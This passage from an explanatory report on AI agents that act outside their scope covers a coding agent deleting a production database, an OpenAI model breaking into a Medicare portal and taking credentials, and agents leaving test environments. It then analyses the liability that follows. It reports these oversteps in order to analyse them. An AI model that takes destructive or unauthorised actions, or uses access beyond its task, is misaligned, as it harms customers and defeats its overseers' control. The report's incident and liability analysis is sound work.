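The missing control was a delay. Deletions through Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, and the customer could undo them until then, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but no stop control could have helped after nine seconds.

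The backups appeared to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories and emails. When he wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, the old route had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours on that route as well, and delays deleting the backups.

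Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had broken a rule against destructive actions. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence because the model generated it after the event in answer to an accusing question. The rule it quoted forbids only destructive "git commands", and git is a tool for tracking changes to code, not for managing storage. A sensible engineer would see that the rule's purpose covered deleting a database, but a bank that relies on such rules should write them more broadly and enforce them outside the agent's instructions.

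### The Medicare portal and the late email

The owner of PocketOS knew about the action within minutes but couldn't undo it. In the second incident, nobody knew for weeks. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) gives the company's own account, and Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes it at length.

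In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model with fewer safeguards than its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the website. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

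The model had no account at Services Australia, but OpenAI had given it live internet access for a task that was supposed to need only published statistics. The missing controls were a restriction on what the model could reach and monitoring that would alert someone while it worked. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. An alert at that point might have stopped it before it reached Medicare.

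The same documents give the dates, in Australian time:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
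| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials all know by this date |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia was also slow. It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI had also found activity at three other agencies. It told the last of them on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

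OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting can prevent errors and needless alarm, but this report was inaccurate despite the delay. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Eighteen days later, it published that the model had retrieved some. Services Australia might have wanted to replace those credentials immediately. A firm should report what it knows, mark what it hasn't confirmed and send corrections.

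The deadlines in the earlier table would have done little to speed this up, even if they had applied in Australia. Data protection law usually requires the organisation holding the data to report a breach, and Services Australia couldn't report one it didn't know about. If no personal records were involved, the duty might not have arisen at all. Australia now plans to fill this gap by creating an AI safety regulator and requiring AI companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, as Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports.

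Kwon also said that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run immediately if a model misuses the internet. Later in October, the company replaced live internet access with a stored copy of the web while training its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). This is the stronger remedy because it works even if nobody is monitoring the model.

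How a company labels an incident can also determine whether outsiders hear about it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI treated this as a security incident and disclosed it the next day, according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It classed an earlier case, in which its agents took over a German wiki, as "misalignment", meaning behaviour that departed from what the developer intended. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters revealed it. OpenAI has since accepted that it needs to disclose more cases of misalignment. The invented bank can avoid the problem by starting the same response whenever the agent acts outside its scope, before anyone settles on an explanation.

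### Telling five causes apart

Investigators need to separate five causes, because each calls for a different repair:

| Cause | The record that shows it | The repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scope | The scope and prompt in force that day, which neither approve nor forbid the action | Rewrite the scope |
| Excess permission | The credential's permissions that day, which include something the scope does not | Remove the permission |
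| A model that disregards a limit | The exact text sent to the model, with a clear prohibition that applied to the action it then requested | Enforce the limit in software, and consider another model |
| Hostile input | The messages, documents and tool results the agent read, including text meant to steer it | Block or isolate such text, and limit what the agent can do after reading it |
| Failed supervision | The times of alerts and replies, and who was on duty | Change the alerts, staffing or authority to stop the agent |

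An agent can attempt an action outside its scope because the scope was vague, because it disregarded a limit or because it received hostile input. The attempt succeeds because the agent has excess permission, and the harm continues because supervision fails. Most serious incidents therefore have more than one cause, and an investigation that stops at the first will leave something unrepaired. An ordinary slip can also start an incident. The dispute agent sent a wrong number, which closed an account only because the agent had excess permission.

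The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, described an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026). The case fits a vague scope, because the assistant achieved what its user had asked for in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved. It couldn't undo what it had done. If the instructions had told it to leave other customers' bookings alone, the same action would count as disregarding a limit, so classifying the case requires the text of the instructions.

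In the PocketOS deletion, the agent clearly had more permission than it needed. It also acted against the apparent purpose of its rules, though part of the fault lies in the rules themselves, because their wording about git left the limit vague. Supervision mattered less, because nobody could have intervened in nine seconds.

Supervision failed most obviously in the Medicare case. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face breach. If they are right, that case showed a similar weakness. OpenAI also gave the Medicare model more internet access than its task needed. Whether the model disregarded a limit depends on its instructions. According to OpenAI, the model was supposed to use published statistics, but a developer's intention counts as a limit on the model only if the instructions it received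 stated that intention.

Hostile input doesn't appear to have contributed to either case, and it is the easiest of the five to miss. If hidden text in a receipt led the dispute agent to close an account, the log of its actions would look the same as if the agent had made a slip. The bank would have to examine the original image, then rerun the case with and without the text.

### What "rogue agent" describes and what it hides

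Computing called the coding agent rogue in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and The Straits Times used the same word for the agent involved in the Medicare breach in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

Each agent chose the harmful step itself, without being told to take it. This matters because a valid credential can make an action look approved. Railway's system accepted the deletion as it would have accepted the same request from PocketOS's own scripts, but PocketOS had never agreed to it.

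But "rogue" also suggests an agent that has abandoned its task and turned against its owner. Both agents were still trying to do their work, and OpenAI reports that its model was looking for the spending figure throughout. The word may lead a manager to watch for hostility and overlook an agent that is trying too hard to finish a routine task, which is the more likely danger in a disputes department.

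Calling an agent "rogue" also obscures decisions that people made. Somebody at PocketOS created a powerful credential and left it in a file. Somebody at Railway designed a route that deleted data immediately. OpenAI's staff ran a model with reduced safeguards on the open internet, reviewed its activity weeks later and sent the warning to a public inbox. After the Hugging Face breach, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026) warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from the institutions behind such systems.

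Blaming only people would also be a mistake. Models differ widely in how often they break rules, so a firm that treats every incident as a credential problem may keep a model it should replace. A useful incident report describes both the agent's action and the human decisions behind it. The invented bank could write: "The agent sent an account number instead of a dispute number and closed three accounts. It could close them because an engineer copied the clerks' permissions to its credential, and nobody compared those permissions with the agent's scope before launch."

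## Assigning responsibility for an action outside scope

An incident report can explain how an agent closed a customer's account but leave open who compensates her, whether the regulator punishes anyone, and what happens to the clerk involved. Different people decide these questions, and their answers don't have to match.

### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Who decides | What they ask | What can follow |
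|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory accountability | A regulator, such as the FCA | Did the firm and its senior managers meet their duties? | A fine, an order to compensate customers, or limits on the firm's business |
| Liability to the injured | A court, or an ombudsman who handles complaints | Does the law entitle this customer to compensation, and from whom? | Compensation |
| Recourse between firms | The firms themselves, or a court that applies their contract | Can the firm that paid recover money from a supplier? | A payment, often up to a fixed cap |
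| Professional discipline | A licensing body or an employer | Did this person fall below the standard of her job? | A warning, dismissal or the loss of a licence |

One wrong closure can trigger all four. Suppose the hypothetical bank pays a customer £300 because the closure made her rent payment fail. The FCA could still fine the bank for weak controls, the bank could try to recover the £300 from the software company, and the clerk who approved the action could face a disciplinary hearing. Discipline doesn't require a financial loss, since a court can refer a lawyer to her regulator for citing invented cases even if her client lost no money.

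### How agency law treats authority

Courts have long had to decide when one person's unapproved act binds another. In agency law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. For example, a bank might tell a human clerk to settle card disputes but never to offer goodwill payments.

The clerk has *actual authority* to do what the bank has told her to do and whatever that plainly implies. This covers refunding a double charge, but not offering an angry customer £100.

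The bank may have to pay the £100 anyway because of *apparent authority*, which depends on what the principal has led the outsider to believe. If the bank put the clerk in charge of its complaints desk, the customer could reasonably assume the clerk was allowed to make the offer. A private instruction doesn't affect a customer who had no way of knowing about it. But the belief has to come from something the bank did, so the clerk's assurance that she has permission isn't enough.

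A principal *ratifies* an unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards. If the manager learns all the facts and relies on the settlement the customer signed in return for the £100, the bank has ratified the deal and can't cancel the payment while keeping the settlement.

An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself took care. English courts ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the job. The employer is often liable even when the employee disobeyed orders. In 1862 a London bus company was held liable for a crash its driver caused by obstructing a rival's bus, although it had forbidden this in writing. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published his colleagues' payroll data to pursue a grudge against the company.

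### Why software is not a legal agent

The dispute agent is not an agent in this legal sense. It can't agree to act for the bank or owe the bank a duty of loyalty, and it has no money to compensate anyone it harms. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

This makes the rule on employers harder to apply. An employer is liable for a wrong its employee committed, but software owes nobody a duty and so can't commit a wrong. A customer therefore has to base her claim on something a person or company did. In the case of the closed accounts, she could point to the engineer who copied the clerks' permissions to the agent's credential, because he is an employee.

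The analogy still helps to decide what customers may rely on. Suppose the agent promises a customer £50 for her trouble, although its scope forbids such offers. A court would have good reason to hold the bank to the promise, because the bank put its own name on the chat, invited her to settle her dispute there and never mentioned the limit. The result should be different if she hid text in a receipt to make the agent promise £2,000, because she knew that the bank had not agreed to it. English contract law similarly stops a person from accepting an offer she knows to be a mistake.

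Managers risk ratifying an agent's out-of-scope actions if they know about them and let them continue. If the weekly samples show the agent making £50 goodwill payments and its owner lets them continue for three months, the bank will struggle to argue later that it never approved them.

However, the Morrisons case is a poor guide, though a firm might cite it to argue that its agent was also acting for its own purposes. The Morrisons employee had a private motive and a life outside the supermarket, whereas the dispute agent runs only because the bank runs it.

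### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. In its defence, Air Canada said that the law should treat the chatbot as distinct from the airline and hold the chatbot itself to account. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It also held that a customer doesn't have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

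Vonk (2026), in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, concludes from the Air Canada case that anything a firm's agent says counts as a statement by the firm. That goes further than the ruling. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a firm that could prove careful testing might have a defence. The case also concerned a false statement rather than an action, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Even so, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, use it to consider the position of companies in South Africa.

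Rulings in two American cases moved towards holding suppliers responsible, though none found a supplier liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In 2024 a federal judge allowed claims against Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Because the alleged agent is the company, this theory avoids the difficulty of treating software as an agent. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a wider group of applicants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another federal judge ruled the same month that a chatbot app could count as a product for claims about its design.

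By July 2026, courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The law on agents' actions is less developed. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability for agents that browse, buy and deal with customers as wide open.

### Regulators and the claim that the AI acted alone

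The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, gives the clearest answer for a firm like the invented bank. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law faces a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. In one example, an agent handles refund requests, and the CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly and the firm to correct problems quickly.

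The comparison between AI agents and employees matters when an agent acts outside its scope, because employers are often liable for acts they had forbidden. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is.

On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the FCA, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications, issued a joint statement. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says it explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which people use to act for themselves. The statement therefore bears more directly on a customer's agent that submits a dispute than on the bank's agent that settles it. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring these products to market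 (summarised in DRCF, 2026). When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later, the CMA (2026) repeated that the usual consumer rules apply and that terms must be fair. A supplier would therefore take a risk by relying on terms that made the user responsible for everything her agent did.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), holds that giving software the power to act does not make the software responsible, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him at a Reuters event on 25 September, where he said that when "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people in order to avoid liability.

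His comparison fits an agent that follows a harmful instruction better than one that acts outside its scope. Nobody told the dispute agent to close an account. The bank is responsible because it gave the agent a credential that could close accounts, and comparing the agent to an obedient tool leaves out that decision. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" is more helpful, since the record of permissions would show what the bank had done. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this creates a federal standard in practice, although a remark at an event is not a rule.

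Ferguson has been more lenient towards the makers of general tools. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because any misuse would be by other people. The FTC withdrew the order after he became chair. It has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. The investigation reportedly covers incidents in which agents got out of their test environments while the developers themselves were running them.

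California has put a similar principle into law. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. The law doesn't by itself make anyone liable, so a claimant still has to prove her case.

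Criminal law leaves a larger gap. The main US hacking statute requires intentional access, which is hard to prove if an agent broke into a system without anyone asking it to. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law".

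### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or firm, and caused a kind of harm the law covers. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the second step as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

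**B < PL**

B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. At the invented bank, comparing the agent's permissions with its scope would take an engineer an afternoon and cost about £200. If a fault in the permissions would cost customers £36,000, the check is worth making whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 0.6 per cent (200/36,000). English courts weigh the same factors without the formula, and would probably find it careless to skip such a cheap check.

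The third step is often harder for a bank's customers. English law seldom allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. A software company that has never dealt with the bank's customers probably hasn't done so. A patient burned by a cream that an AI prescribed doesn't face this obstacle, because her injury is physical.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her. She doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply in national law from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The company that made the agent counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective model inside it can also be liable. Both can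 also be liable for defects that arise after sale through updates they control.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, and presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, that the claimant has shown to be likely.

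The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it matters far more to the supplier of a prescribing agent than to the supplier of a dispute agent. A clinic that only uses a prescribing agent isn't its manufacturer, but it can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent.

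The EU's new product liability directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an agent sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Each member state also has to put the directive into its own law. If a country is late in doing so, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, although the courts there should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A supplier therefore has to check the law of each country where it sells. The UK is outside the directive, and its older product liability law doesn't clearly cover software that comes without a physical product.

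### Forty closed accounts

Suppose the invented bank never found the fault in its agent's credential. The agent asks a clerk to approve marking 40 finished disputes as closed. Her screen shows 40 dispute titles, and she approves the list. The agent then sends account numbers instead of dispute numbers, and the account system closes 40 customers' accounts. The bank never approved the agent to close accounts, so all 40 closures are outside its scope.

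| Who | Facts that make the position worse | Facts that make it better |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | The agent had closed three accounts earlier, and nobody removed the permission | Staff reopened all 40 accounts within an hour |
| Its senior manager | She received a warning about the permission and put off the repair until after launch | She had ordered a check of every permission and received a signed report that it was complete |
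| The agent's supplier | It asked for the wide permission to make installation easier | Its instructions told the bank to limit the credential to dispute records |
| The model provider | It replaced the model without the notice it had promised, and the new version confuses record numbers far more often | It supplied the agreed version, with an error rate it had disclosed |
| The reviewer | Her screen warned that the action would close 40 accounts | She saw only dispute titles and had one minute to approve them |

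The bank has to compensate the customers in almost every version of this case. Its terms promise two months' notice before it closes an account, so each closure breaks a contract. The customers don't have to prove that the bank was careless or find out which company's software failed. They can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service without paying for a lawyer. Reopening the accounts quickly reduces what the bank owes, but it doesn't undo the breach. The bank's conduct before the closures matters more to the FCA, which would have a much stronger case if there had been three earlier warnings than if the closures were the first sign of a problem.

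The senior manager doesn't normally owe the customers anything herself. Her risk is regulatory and depends on whether she took reasonable steps. A signed report that turned out to be wrong would still help her if she had good reason to trust it, but it would help less if she knew the engineer who signed it had also set up the credential.

The customers have no contract with the supplier, and a negligence claim against it would probably fail because their losses are financial. The supplier's main legal risk is therefore a claim by the bank. A tool that accepts any kind of record number is poorly designed, but the bank's engineers connected it to the account system and gave it the permission. On those facts alone, a court might well put more of the blame on the bank, though an email in which the supplier asked for the clerks' full permissions could shift more of it to the supplier.

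The model provider will probably pay nothing, because it sold a general model that sometimes sends a wrong number, and both firms should have planned for that. If the supplier bought the model, the bank may have no contract with the provider, so any claim would have to go through the supplier. The four UK regulators' March paper on agents recognises this difficulty. The law firm Ashurst calls it the "many hands" problem, in which accountability is split between model providers, system providers and deployers, and becomes harder to trace as errors spread between systems.

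The reviewer had about a second and a half for each title, and however careful she was, she couldn't have seen an account number that her screen didn't show. English law lets an employer sue a careless employee for the cost of her mistake, but employers very rarely do so, and here the bank would have no case. If the screen had warned her plainly, retraining or a formal warning might be fair, but the bank would still owe the customers the same amount.

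Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that responsibility will fall on whoever wrote an agent's instructions, gave it its powers or kept the records of what it did. At the invented bank, the engineer gave the agent the power to close accounts, and somebody should have checked his work. Without the record of the credential's permissions, an investigator might see only the clerk's approval.

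### Who finally pays

Suppose 39 customers lose £300 each and one loses £24,300 because her house purchase falls through, for a total of £36,000. The bank spends another £84,000 on investigation, repairs and extra staff, bringing the total cost to £120,000. The bank and the supplier then agree that each was half responsible.

The supplier's share would be £60,000, but software contracts often cap liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. The bank pays £4,000 a month, so the cap is £48,000. The rest depends on the bank's insurance:

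| Situation | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | £60,000 | £0 | £60,000 |
| Cap, and a policy that excludes AI | £48,000 | £0 | £72,000 |
| Cap, and a policy that covers AI above the first £50,000 | £48,000 | £22,000 | £50,000 |
| Bank wholly at fault, and a policy that excludes AI | £0 | £0 | £120,000 |

The cap doesn't grow with the harm. If the agent closed 4,000 accounts and the cost rose a hundredfold to £12 million, the supplier would still pay £48,000, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, and the two firms could argue for months about whether the loss from a failed house purchase counts as indirect. Before signing the contract, the bank should negotiate a higher cap for actions outside scope, although the supplier will probably charge for it.

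The law limits what contracts can do. In the UK a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses in its standard terms only if the exclusion is reasonable. Courts tend to uphold caps that two well-advised companies have negotiated. Unfair terms don't bind consumers, so the bank couldn't avoid paying its customers by adding a clause about AI errors to the terms of their accounts.

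Insurance for AI errors is becoming less certain. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. For policies that include professional and directors' liability, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI failures. A bank should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an agent that acts without approval. FCA rules forbid firms from insuring against the regulator's fines.

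### Proposals for allocating liability

**Strict liability for deployers.** The deployer would pay for harm its agent caused, however careful the deployer had been. The argument for this rule is that the deployer chose to use the agent, profits from it, and can usually be identified by an injured person. The invented bank's customers already get similar protection from their contracts, so the change would matter more to outsiders, such as a landlord who lost rent because a tenant's account had closed. The main objection is that a small clinic would pay for faults in a model it can neither inspect nor repair. The clinic might reasonably decide not to use an agent, even one that made fewer mistakes than its staff.

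**Duties on providers.** A provider can fix a fault once for everybody. If 500 deployers each spent £400 working around a flaw in a tool, they would spend £200,000 in total, while the provider might repair it for £20,000. In the US Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, whereas a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports. Providers can fairly reply that they don't control the deployer's permissions, and even a good model could have closed the 40 accounts after one ordinary slip.

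CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and rules that would make agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. A fiduciary duty would suit an agent that shops for a customer. It is less clear how it would work for the dispute agent, which serves the bank while deciding what the customer receives.

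Under fault-based rules, each party would pay only if it had been careless, so a firm that tested its agent and limited its access would be less likely to be held liable. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. But the injured person has to prove fault, often with records that the defendant holds, and few people would hire an expert to examine an agent's logs over a loss of £300. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

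Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of the responsibility for a self-driving car's actions before anyone is hurt. Each authorised car will have a named company that is responsible for how it drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for most driving offences, but must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

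Cars fit such a scheme more easily than AI agents do, because the state approves each system and motor insurance is already compulsory. An AI agent may be harmless in one firm and dangerous in another, depending on its tools, so a statute for all agents would probably be too vague to be much use. The approach is more promising for narrow uses that a regulator already approves, such as renewing prescriptions. The best part to copy is the order of payment, in which the injured person is paid first and the companies argue about fault afterwards. For that to work fairly, the law would also have to limit suppliers' liability caps. Otherwise, the deployer would pay first and be unable to recover most of the money from a supplier that was at fault.

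### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system and the company behind it.

A common example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against driver inattention.

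Experiments suggest the public makes similar judgements. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, gave people descriptions of crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made an error, people mostly blamed that one. When both did, people blamed the human more than the machine. A bank that finds both a faulty credential and a careless approval should therefore expect people to focus on the approval.

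The nearest person is sometimes at fault. Vasquez had a simple duty to watch the road, and excusing everyone who works with automation would give reviewers less reason to pay attention. This is a fair argument for blaming people who could have prevented the harm, but it doesn't justify blaming the clerk who saw 40 dispute titles and no account numbers.

Another reply is that the law can direct responsibility elsewhere. The Automated Vehicles Act protects the person in the driving seat, and the senior managers regime holds someone with power over budgets and staffing responsible for the system. But a senior manager can also be blamed for failures she had little power to prevent, if a firm makes her responsible for an agent and then refuses her the staff to check it. Utah's renewal pilot shields the named doctor from some discipline but not from patients' lawsuits.

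A firm can reduce the danger by deciding what it will hold a reviewer responsible for before anything goes wrong. For each kind of approval, the invented bank could record what the clerk sees, how long she has and what she can refuse. If the screen doesn't show which records the agent will change, her approval can't count as a check on those changes, and the bank should either add that information or assign the check to someone who has it.
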